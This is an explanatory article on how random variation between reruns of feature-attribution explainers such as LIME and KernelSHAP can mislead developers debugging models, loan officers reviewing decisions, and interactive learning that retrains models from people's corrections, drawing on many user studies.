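A developer who debugs a model with attributions usually has to decide whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, which feature to remove, which of two models to keep, and whether a repair worked. In each case, explainer noise can cause the developer to react to a problem or an improvement that isn't there (a false alarm) or overlook a real one (a miss).

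The harm depends on which part of the explanation the developer reads. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-one of them called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information", and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Eighteen also paid close attention to the order of those features, and 16 checked whether one feature ranked above another, such as salary above credit score. The set of top features and their order are what change most easily between runs. Nineteen looked at the sign of each attribution, which is safer to rely on because noise rarely changes the sign of a large attribution.

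The interviewees mostly ignored the size of the attributions when comparing explanations. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods can't be compared directly, which is reasonable for LIME and SHAP. But numbers from two runs of the same explainer can be compared, so they are worth checking when a list changes.

### Finding a spurious feature

A developer would hope to catch a feature like the bank's broker column. For the refused applicant, missed payments ranks first in nearly every run of the explainer, but the other two features in the top three vary because several have similar attributions. If the broker column is one of them in 40 percent of runs, a developer who runs the explainer once has a 60 percent chance of not seeing it, and may conclude that the model doesn't rely on it.

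If the developer explains five similar applicants once each, the chance of missing the broker every time falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. But more lists also give minor features more chances to appear. If each of the 14 minor features makes the top three in 2 percent of runs by chance, and these appearances are independent, the chance that at least one appears in the five lists is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or 76 percent. A developer who investigates every odd feature will probably find the broker, but will probably also waste time on something the model barely uses. Counting appearances helps to tell them apart, because the broker should be in about two of the five lists and most minor features in none.

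Noise is much less likely to hide a large fault, such as a *leaked* feature, than a moderate one like the broker column. A leaked feature contains information that won't exist yet when the model makes a real prediction. If the bank's training data included the number of debt-collection letters sent to each borrower, that column would predict default almost perfectly, since the bank only sends letters after people stop paying. The model would rely on it so heavily that an error of 0.02 would be unlikely to push it off the list.

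### Choosing what to remove

The bank may want to keep only one of its two overlapping columns, income and debt share. In run A from the previous section, debt share made the top three and income didn't, which makes income look like the one to drop. Run B would have led the bank to drop debt share instead. Either choice may be harmless, because the model can get similar information from the remaining column. The result could be worse if the developer only has time to investigate the top three features. After run B, the developer would check missed payments, income and years in job, but not the broker, which would stay in the model.

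A developer who acts on the highest-ranked feature also tends to overestimate its importance. If four features each have a true attribution of 0.045 and a standard error of 0.02, the one ranked first will have an estimated attribution of about 0.066 on average, because the largest of four random errors is usually well above zero. On the next run, the estimate for that feature will average 0.045, so a useless repair made between the two runs would seem to have reduced the attribution by almost a third.

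### Comparing two models

Suppose the bank has two candidate models that rely on the broker equally, and the broker appears in the top three in 40 percent of runs for each model. If the developer runs one explanation per model, exactly one of the two lists will include the broker in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent of comparisons. In those cases, the developer would prefer the model whose list happened to leave the broker out.

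Someone comparing the two lists would also often miss a real improvement. If the second model relied on the broker much less, so that the broker appeared in only 10 percent of runs, both lists would leave it out in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent of comparisons.

The same errors can occur in automatic monitoring, where a program compares the attributions of new cases with those of old ones to detect changes in the data. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), LIME's explanations can be unstable because they depend on how it defines the neighbourhood of a case, and this can lead to both false positives and false negatives. In the paper's tests, though, LIME detected changes about as well as SHAP. Monitoring uses whole distributions of attributions, so much of the noise in individual explanations probably averages out.

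In *An Empirical Study on the Stability of Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues compared explanations across many pairs of models that predict which source files contain bugs. The data came from 32 releases of nine open-source Java projects. The explainers were LIME-HPO, a version of LIME that searches for a good number of samples, and BreakDown, which works through the features one at a time and adds up their contributions. The researchers changed the model in one of three ways and measured the share of the top ten features that stayed the same.

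| What changed | LIME-HPO | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing of the training data | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Type of model | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Releases used for training | 0.52 | 0.59 |

These numbers make the agreement look stronger than it is, because the researchers had already dropped redundant features, leaving only 22 to 27 to choose from. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 25 features would share four on average, for an overlap of 0.40. For one file that both a logistic regression and a decision tree predicted to be buggy, LIME-HPO's two lists shared only two features, fewer than expected by chance. A third explainer, PyExplainer, scored 0.80 on a different dataset after rebalancing, but there were only 15 features to choose from, so chance alone would give 0.67.

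Some of the difference between these explanations may be real, because each comparison involved two different models, which can reach the same prediction for different reasons. Shin and colleagues take the results as a sign that the explainers can be unreliable, but they fixed LIME's random seed, which should have removed some of the explainer noise. BreakDown's lists also changed, even though it doesn't fit a surrogate to random samples. The study didn't measure how much explanations vary when rerun on an unchanged model, so it cannot show how much of the difference was noise.

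The same study included a survey of 14 graduate students with two to five years of Java experience. They read pairs of explanations for the same file and judged whether both led to the same understanding of the prediction. Depending on the type of question, 10 to 12 of them said they did not. So readers notice when a list changes and draw different conclusions from it. But because the explanations came from different models, a different understanding may have been the right response.

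### Did the repair work?

Another refused applicant's explanation gives the broker channel an attribution of 0.12. After the bank removes the careless broker's loans from the training data and retrains the model, a new explanation for the same applicant gives 0.09. The developer knows from earlier reruns that this attribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs.

As in the earlier example of debt share and income, the difference between two such numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so the fall of 0.03 is only 1.06 standard deviations. If the repair had done nothing, a single pair of runs would still show a fall at least that large about 14 percent of the time. A single pair would also miss a real fall of 0.03 in the attribution about 14 percent of the time, showing no change or even a rise.

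Averaging several runs on each side makes both mistakes rarer:

| Runs on each side | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a fall of 0.03 or more if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.006 | About 1 in a million |

These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If the averages over 20 runs are still 0.12 and 0.09, noise no longer plausibly explains the fall.

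With a single pair of runs, the risk of being misled may be higher than 14 percent, because developers tend to repair features whose attributions looked high. If the true attribution was 0.10 and the first run came out one standard deviation too high, a second run would give 0.09 or less 31 percent of the time, with no change in the model.

Even with 20 runs on each side, the developer can't tell whether removing the broker's loans caused the fall, because retraining alone can change an attribution. To rule out retraining as the cause, the developer would also have to retrain on the original data a few times and check how much the attribution changes.

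A secondary experiment by Patel gives a rough idea of how much retraining can add to the change in an explanation. Patel trained a new random forest on ages grouped into bins, instead of feeding binned ages to the old one. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed about twice as much as it had with the old forest and five bins, although the two forests predicted almost equally well. Some of the extra change may come from training on binned data rather than from retraining noise.

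The developer should also check the remaining attribution. At 0.09, it is still three-quarters of the original, so the repair has removed only part of the model's reliance on the broker for this applicant.

### Why use the same seed on both sides?

A developer can reduce noise in a before-and-after comparison with less computation by giving the explainer the same seed both times. LIME can then create the same synthetic applicants for both models, and KernelSHAP can draw the same subsets of features. If those samples raise the broker's attribution by chance before the repair, they will probably raise it afterwards too, and most of the error cancels when the developer subtracts one attribution from the other.

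The variance of the difference between two attributions A and B is

Var(A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of each attribution and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With separate seeds, ρ is zero and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.028, as before. If sharing a seed raises the correlation to 0.9, the standard deviation drops to 0.009. A fall of 0.03 is then 3.4 standard deviations, and noise would produce one that large only about once in 2,500 comparisons. One pair with a shared seed is worth ten pairs with separate seeds in this case. If the model hasn't changed at all, the two runs are identical and the difference is exactly zero.

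The correlation is higher when the two models are more similar. Patel's main experiment shared seeds in this way and was a favourable case because the model stayed the same. Patel repeated the KernelSHAP comparison with three different seeds. With ages grouped into three equal-width bins, the median change in age's share of the total attribution was 5.17, 5.16 and 5.16 percentage points. Taking the median over 120 cases also helped keep these numbers consistent.

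Patel ran LIME with the same seed before and after applying ten equal-width bins, and could therefore measure a median change only 6 percent as large as the typical change between two reruns. A developer who used a different seed for each run would have seen almost only noise.

The same seed doesn't guarantee the same samples, however. LIME takes its bins and category frequencies from a reference dataset. If the bank supplies the old training data before the repair and the new data after it, LIME will generate different synthetic applicants. Removing a column can also change the samples, because the explainer needs fewer random values for each synthetic applicant. The developer needs to use the same reference data or background rows for both models and check that the sampled inputs match.

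Sharing a seed between two runs makes the difference between their attributions more accurate, but not the attributions themselves. An unlucky sample could give 0.14 and 0.11 when the true values are 0.12 and 0.09, or it could keep the broker off the top-three list in both runs. Running several pairs, with a different shared seed for each pair, reduces both risks.

### What do developers do when explanations disagree?

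Developers often have more than one explanation of the same prediction, but usually from different explainers. Of the 25 people Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers also measured disagreement, using enough samples that adding more would hardly have changed the explanations. For a dataset with seven features, they had KernelSHAP evaluate all 128 subsets of the features. Their measurements therefore show how much the methods differ, rather than how often two runs of the same method differ.

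In a separate online survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 24 or 25 people (the paper gives both numbers) to choose between conflicting explanations of a neural network's predictions about defendants. Each person saw five pairs of explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

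The survey also asked how participants dealt with disagreements in their own work. Fourteen had experienced them. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the disagreement, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, is based on 12 of these 14 people.

When two conflicting explanations come from the same method, a developer can't choose between them by picking the method with the better theory. They can still choose by intuition, but that is risky. A developer who expects income to matter may keep the run that lists income and dismiss the run that lists the broker as noise. Spurious features often look out of place, so they may be the easiest to dismiss.

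Many readers don't question a list of important features even when it's badly wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience about a model that predicts income. Some saw genuine explanations, while others saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The second group had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for deployment as the first group did. Few people in either group expressed suspicion. Those with more machine-learning experience rated the model less ready for deployment. If people are still willing to deploy a model after seeing a reversed ranking, they are unlikely to be deterred when two features swap places because of a random seed.

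### Is instability the main reason developers miss faults?

Probably not. In several experiments, people missed faults even though rerun noise played little or no part.

Before their survey, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the same income model. They had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. Four of the 11 participants noticed. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that three categories of employer were the same category under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

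Sampling noise can't account for these misses. Six participants worked with a model simple enough to read directly, without a surrogate. The other five used the SHAP library on a model made of decision trees, and SHAP can calculate attributions for such a model directly from the trees instead of sampling subsets.

A more recent experiment had a similar result with both LIME and SHAP. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, asked 21 people to check whether a model of California house prices worked as intended. Fourteen were computer science students, and the others were professional developers, data scientists and researchers. Weber had replaced some of the income values and swapped the labels on two columns, longitude and number of households. Two people found a fault using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME. The participants' confidence in the model was still high.

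Noise probably doesn't explain why participants missed the swapped labels. Longitude is one of the most important features in that dataset, so with the labels swapped, "number of households" should have appeared near the top in almost any run, with longitude far below latitude. The participants had to realise that this ranking made no sense. Weber didn't test a group without explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment whether LIME and SHAP helped at all.

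In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) distinguished whether an explanation reveals a fault from whether people act on it. They trained a model to tell birds from dogs using pictures that always showed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it classified empty backgrounds with 97 percent accuracy. The attributions revealed this reliance on the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, LIME's attributions scored 0.88 and KernelSHAP's 0.78 for similarity to the pattern expected from a model that uses only the background.

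The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. They saw attributions from three other methods and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. The explanations seem to have made a difference with two of the methods, but people were still unsure. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Two of the three methods involve no random sampling, so noise probably doesn't explain the hesitation.

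Finding a fault is harder when the developer doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a planted hospital tag, striped pattern or blurred background. The attribution methods usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but did poorly with the blur. They also produced false alarms. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the attributions and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, and still 0.46 to 0.61 when it didn't.

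A developer who looks only at pictures without the tag has an even bigger problem, because an attribution can't highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training images and then misclassified a test image without the patch. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction, couldn't reveal the cause. This problem should be less severe for tables. Every applicant has some value in the channel column, so even someone who applied at a branch gets an attribution for it.

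The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. When the researchers didn't mention the planted signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about the signals, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method tests whether a model responds to a concept the user names in advance, so the developer must already suspect something.

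None of these experiments showed people explanations from two runs of the same explainer with different seeds. They therefore don't measure how often noise alone would change a developer's decision, although they do find that other obstacles are large.

Explanations can still be useful for debugging. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a bird classifier. In its training photographs, for example, every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and no other species did. Participants could look at explanations of single images, summaries of the features behind each class, and comparisons between correct and incorrect predictions.

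Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs, and the average score was 3.5, with half a point for identifying a bug without suggesting a suitable fix. This is more encouraging than Weber's result, but the conditions were easier. The tool offered many kinds of explanation, and participants explored it freely before the researchers discussed four specific failures with them. The paper's charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs.

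Even with this help, people tended to overlook faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them. Some formed a theory from very few images, didn't check it against other images, and proposed the wrong fix. Developers who work this way are also the most vulnerable to explainer noise, because they may never look at enough explanations to notice that one was a fluke.

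## How do inconsistent explanations affect people who review a model's decisions?

A developer can rerun an explainer as often as time allows, but a loan officer who reviews the bank's refusals usually gets one explanation per applicant, from one run. The inconsistency is then *hidden*, because the officer can't know whether another run would have produced different reasons. It becomes *visible* when someone sees two conflicting explanations of the same prediction, for example because the bank's software reruns the explainer each time an officer opens the file.

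Reviewers who don't know that a model's explanations are inconsistent can end up acting on a reason that is partly due to random sampling. Seeing the inconsistency may make them more careful, but it may also make them doubt a sound prediction.

### What can go wrong when a reviewer sees only one run?

Suppose either of two loan officers could handle the refused applicant's file, and one would see run A and the other run B. The applicant, the model and the estimate of 0.62 are the same in both runs, and both lists start with missed payments. The first officer's list continues with debt share and the broker channel. That officer knows the bank has dropped the careless broker, and may set the model's estimate aside and assess the application from scratch. The second officer's list continues with income and years in job, which look like ordinary reasons to refuse a loan, so that officer lets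 the refusal stand.

The bank also has to tell the applicant why it refused. After run A, its letter would cite debt share, and the applicant might spend savings on paying off a car loan. After run B, the letter would cite income and time in the job, and the applicant might keep the savings and wait. Averaged over the two runs, debt share and income each contribute 0.05, so neither letter is clearly right. Removing either contribution would lower the estimate only to about 0.57, still above the bank's limit of 0.50. This is a rough guide, because an attribution compares the applicant with past applicants and doesn't predict the effect of changing one feature. Only missed payments, at 0.17, has an attribution large enough to reverse the refusal by itself, and it is on both lists.

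If the applicant appeals, the bank may rerun the explainer to check its original reasons. Unless the bank kept the first explanation, or the seed and background data used to produce it, it may get run B's explanation instead and be unable to show why its letter named debt share. The applicant could reasonably suspect that the bank had made up the reason, and the bank's own staff couldn't tell whether the model had changed since the refusal. This may not be rare, since even the top feature often changed between runs for the 45,000 borrowers in Hwang and colleagues' study.

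### Do explanations change reviewers' decisions?

An applicant's letter can be wrong even if the officer ignored the explanation. But differences between reruns of the explanation can change the officer's decision only if explanations influence decisions, and trials with professional fraud analysts suggest that this influence is often small.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with three analysts who review orders for a large online retailer. The retailer's model scores each order for risk, and the analysts mostly handle orders that are too risky to approve automatically but not risky enough to reject. The researchers assigned 500 past transactions to each of seven conditions. In five conditions, the analysts saw the model's score and a list of six features.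 Three of these used lists from real explainers: LIME, TreeSHAP (SHAP for decision trees) and TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models). The fourth used random features, and the fifth used deliberately irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | Frauds caught | Average seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
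| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

None of the real explainers significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and the random and irrelevant lists gave similar results. If analysts do about as well with random features as with real ones, swapping the third and fourth features in a list is unlikely to affect their average performance much.

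The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, though. About 15 percent of the transactions were fraudulent, or roughly 75 per condition, and the analysts caught fewer frauds with every kind of list than with the score alone. The random and irrelevant lists were also shown last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. An average can also stay the same while individual decisions change in opposite directions, which matters to the people those decisions affect.

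An earlier trial with the same retailer is relevant to the case of the two loan officers. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave some of the same transactions to all three analysts and checked how often pairs of them made the same decision. Pairs agreed in 77 percent of cases when they saw only the transaction data and in 63 percent when they also saw the model's score. When an explanation was added, agreement was 64 percent with SHAP, 69 percent with TreeInterpreter and 85 percent with LIME.

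The LIME figure is less impressive than it looks. It is based on about 13 transactions, and LIME's lists were very similar across transactions, with one feature appearing in 90 percent of the lists. The researchers also fixed LIME's random seed, so the analysts never saw how the lists vary with the seed. They might have agreed less if each had received a run with a different seed.

The largest of these trials, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 case reviews. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, most of which differ in how they fill in absent features. The researchers trained models to predict the attributions in a single step, which removed the noise between reruns and left only the differences between versions, which more samples would not remove. No version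 made participants more accurate than they were without an explanation.

None of these trials compared reviewers who saw different runs of the same explainer. A limited search of preprints found no trial that randomly assigns reruns to reviewers and measures their decisions, so the size of the effect on real decisions is unknown.

Evidence from outside the workplace also suggests that people don't rely much on explanations to check a model's decisions. Chu, Roy and Andreas (*Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, 2020) asked 1,058 people online to guess ages from photographs of faces. Most first saw a neural network's guess, and some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly influenced it. One group saw genuine heatmaps, which focused on the face. Another saw heatmaps from a network that had learned a misleading link between age and background brightness. A third saw random patches that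 mostly missed the face.

People's guesses were off by 10.0 years on average without help and 8.4 years with the network's guess. Adding heatmaps made little difference. The average error was 8.0 years with genuine heatmaps, 8.5 with misleading ones and 8.7 with random ones. The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's, and neither the misleading nor the random heatmaps reduced it significantly. An effect is still possible, since the data are compatible with random heatmaps moving guesses up to 1.5 years further from the network's.

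This result applies only partly to a loan officer. The heatmaps came from a method for neural networks rather than from LIME or KernelSHAP, and highlighted pixels are harder to judge than named features. An officer may well see that "application channel" is an odd reason to refuse a loan. The fraud analysts did notice when the listed features were random or irrelevant, and rated the available information as much worse, but they did not escalate more transactions to senior colleagues.

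### Can an explanation raise confidence without improving decisions?

Explanations can make reviewers more confident in their decisions, which may be the main danger of hidden inconsistency. In a 2022 trial, analysts were sure of 24 percent of their decisions when they saw only the data and the model's score. With explanations, this rose to 27 percent for TreeSHAP, 33 percent for TreeInterpreter and 36 percent for LIME, although the increase for TreeSHAP was not statistically significant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that explanations raised confidence.

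*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction by showing them one at a time. Twenty-seven people solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each with a missing panel. They chose an answer alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw either a heatmap or a written explanation from a language model. They could change their answer after each step.

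| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

Explanations can help more when readers can check them. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave people questions from a law-school admission test and an AI system that was right 60 percent of the time. The 20 people who saw a language model's reasoning got 72.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 48.5 percent for the 20 who saw only the AI's answer. Unlike written reasoning, a list of attributions contains no argument that a reader can check for mistakes. The puzzle result is therefore probably the better guide to what a loan officer would do, although neither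 experiment used LIME or SHAP.

If the same thing happens at the bank, both loan officers will be more confident after reading their lists, even though the lists differ. They may also find it harder to settle a disagreement, since each can point to an explanation from the bank's own software.

Readers' trust can depend heavily on which features they see. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated an explanation that left both out and included features experts expected, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's actual rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still mislead in this way, because other features can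 carry the same information as the missing ones.

They designed their explanation, a set of rules for the whole model, to mislead. But random variation between runs can have a similar effect by accident when it pushes a suspicious feature off the list. This variation also makes deliberate deception easy. If the broker appears in the top three in 40 percent of runs, someone who runs the explainer three times has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting at least one list without it, and can put that list in the file.

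### How do people react when they can see the inconsistency?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with explanations, and three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

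People agreed with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and with 69.7 percent when it contradicted itself. Without an explanation, they agreed with about 73 percent. The contradictions therefore roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. People may have been less willing to accept a wrong answer to those three questions even without a contradiction. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject correct answers.

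The material was also text from a language model, and the contradiction appeared within a single response. A careful reader could use the contradiction to find the right answer, since 213 million is only about half of 430 million. A loan officer who sees runs A and B cannot do this, because the difference between them is not evidence about whether the applicant will repay.

The inconsistency could still prompt the officer to look more closely. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. When participants noticed an inconsistency, they often asked more questions to resolve it. One saw two different years for the launch of Tesla's first car, checked the facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. The officer could similarly check the applicant's payslips and payment history.

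In another experiment, which used actual LIME explanations, Reingold, Shen and Talati (*Dissenting Explanations*, 2023) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were real or fake, and analysed 178 responses. Everyone saw the same model's predictions for 20 reviews, and eight of the predictions were wrong. One group also saw the words that LIME identified as supporting each prediction. Another group saw those words together with a second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it.

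The group that saw both sides agreed with significantly fewer of the wrong predictions. They also agreed with fewer wrong predictions than a group that saw one model's evidence for and against its own prediction, so having more to read doesn't fully explain the difference. But total accuracy did not change significantly. With only two possible answers, rejecting more wrong predictions should raise accuracy unless people also reject more correct ones. Either the gain was too small to detect in total accuracy, or mistakes on the other 12 reviews offset some of it.

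This experiment is closer to the loan officer's situation because it used LIME, but the disagreement was between two models that made opposite predictions. When LIME is rerun twice on the bank's model, the estimate is 0.62 both times and only the reasons differ.

### Do people judge inconsistent models too harshly?

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) reports interviews with learning-science experts who also teach, 15 in the main study and five in pilots. The experts imagined running a large course in which either two teaching assistants or two models helped them identify struggling students. The models had the same design and an accuracy of 96.65 percent. The assistants and the models had the same information about the students.

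The experts considered three students. The two sources made the same prediction for the first two, with slightly different reasons for the first and completely different reasons for the second. For the third, their predictions differed too. The experts' trust in the models fell as the disagreement grew, with a considerable drop at the second student, while their trust in the assistants stayed the same. All 15 believed that two assistants could agree that a student was struggling but disagree about why. Three couldn't imagine this happening with two models of the same design, even though retraining alone can cause it.

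At least some of this distrust seems unwarranted. If two accurate models agree that a student is struggling, the prediction should become more credible, even if their explanations differ. Explanations do deserve less trust when they conflict. The interviewers asked which sources the experts would trust, which doesn't separate trust in the prediction from trust in the explanation.

The study used a few imagined cases and two different models, so it can't show how people react to reruns of the same model. A loan officer might be less forgiving when a rerun gives a different explanation, because most people expect the same software to give the same answer about the same file. The officer might also treat the difference as a technical glitch.

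People can also overlook visible inconsistency. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. For two groups of 25 people, they added random noise to the scores. Participants studied 20 examples, including two sentences that each appeared more than once, and then predicted how the program would label new sentences. The groups with the noisy program predicted significantly worse than the groups without noise, but they did not rate the program as less predictable.

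The noise was in the program itself, and these groups saw no explanations, so this is only indirect evidence about explainers. But it suggests that inconsistency spread over many cases is easy to overlook. The graduate students in Shin and colleagues' survey noticed differences between explanations, but they saw the two versions side by side. An officer who sees one list today and another next month is less likely to notice.

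Even showing people how much an explanation varies may not improve their decisions. In *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), people who saw attributions with uncertainty ranges understood the system better but took longer, and their decisions did not improve. The ranges came from measurement error in the inputs rather than from reruns.

### Is visible inconsistency a useful warning?

That depends on which predictions it leads people to reject. Suppose a reviewer has to choose between two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, and the model is right in a share p of cases. If seeing an inconsistency lowers the reviewer's agreement with wrong predictions by w and with correct predictions by c, the reviewer's accuracy changes by

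(1 − p)w − pc

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, w was 13.6 percentage points and the AI system was right half the time. At that accuracy, the contradictions would help as long as they lowered agreement with correct answers by less than 13.6 points. Becoming suspicious of everything does more harm when the model is more accurate, so with a model that is right in 90 percent of cases, the same contradictions would help only if agreement with correct answers fell by less than 1.5 points.

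Inconsistency would be a much better warning if it occurred mainly when the model was wrong. Disagreement between two models may partly meet this condition, since the cases on which good models disagree are often hard. Rerun noise is a weaker clue, because features with similar attributions can swap ranks even when the prediction is correct. Confident predictions can also have the less stable explanations, as they did for the 45,000 borrowers. An officer who treated every unstable list as a sign of a bad prediction would often suspect the wrong cases.

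Inconsistency that reviewers can see is more useful as a warning about the reasons than about the prediction. An officer who sees both run A and run B can rely on missed payments as a reason, because it has the same large attribution in both. The officer should not read much into the order of debt share, income, years in job and the broker channel, or give the applicant any one of them as the decisive reason. The difference between the runs is no reason to doubt the estimate of 0.62. The broker's appearance in one run might be a reason to doubt it, because the bank knows something about that broker that the model doesn't, and the officer should report that appearance to the developers.

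## What happens when people's corrections of explanations are used to retrain the model?

A loan officer who spots the broker channel in an explanation can report it, but somebody else still has to fix the model. In *explanatory interactive learning*, a person's correction of an explanation goes directly into the training data for the next round. Noise in the explainer can then affect the next model too.

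### How does a correction become training data?

The best-known method is CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2018) introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (The name is a joke: a caipirinha contains lime.) It builds on *active learning*, in which a program chooses the examples a person should label, often the ones the model is least sure about. Suppose the bank runs CAIPI on a pool of past loans whose outcomes an annotator can look up. Each round has five steps:

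1. The program picks a loan from the pool, and the current model predicts whether the borrower defaulted.
2. LIME explains the prediction.
3. The annotator checks the prediction against the real outcome, and checks the explanation for features that shouldn't matter.
4. The program adds the loan to the training data with its correct label, together with any extra examples that result from the annotator's correction. It also removes the loan from the pool.
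5. The program retrains the model. The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget of rounds runs out.

What the annotator supplies in step 3 depends on what went wrong:

| Case | What the annotator supplies |
|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Nothing more |
| Wrong prediction | The correct label, but no correction of the explanation |
| Right for the wrong reasons | The features that the explanation wrongly lists as relevant |

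Ordinary active learning cannot handle the last case, because the label is already correct. For each feature the annotator marks, CAIPI adds a fixed number of *counterexamples*, which are copies of the loan with the same label but a different value for that feature. Say the model correctly predicts that a borrower who came through a broker defaulted, and the annotator marks the application channel. With three counterexamples per correction, CAIPI adds three copies in which the borrower applied at a branch, online or by phone, and still defaulted.

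A linear model, which scores a borrower as w · x + b, shows why this helps. Take two copies, x₁ and x₂, that differ only in the channel. If the model gives both the same score, then

w · (x₁ − x₂) = 0

and changing the channel has no effect on the score. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because the model only has to classify both copies correctly, but the counterexamples push it in that direction.

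### Do corrections improve the model?

People's corrections can improve the model a lot when they are perfect. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), a shorter version of the earlier paper, includes a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The researchers added a decoy patch of 4 × 4 pixels to a random corner of each picture. The patch's shade indicated the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures.

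A neural network trained on these pictures classified 97.8 percent of the training set correctly but only 48.2 percent of the test set. Adding one counterexample per training picture, with the patch's shade randomised, raised test accuracy to 82.1 percent. Three counterexamples per picture raised it to 85.1 percent, and five to 85.8 percent.

The researchers changed exactly the right pixels in every training picture, so noise in LIME could not affect this result. In their other experiments, LIME's explanations determined what got corrected, but a simulated annotator marked every irrelevant feature in each explanation and no relevant ones.

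Even perfect corrections sometimes failed to steer the model. In one task, two rules about coloured squares fitted all the data equally well. Corrections moved one kind of linear model towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on another kind that was poorly suited to rules based on a few features.

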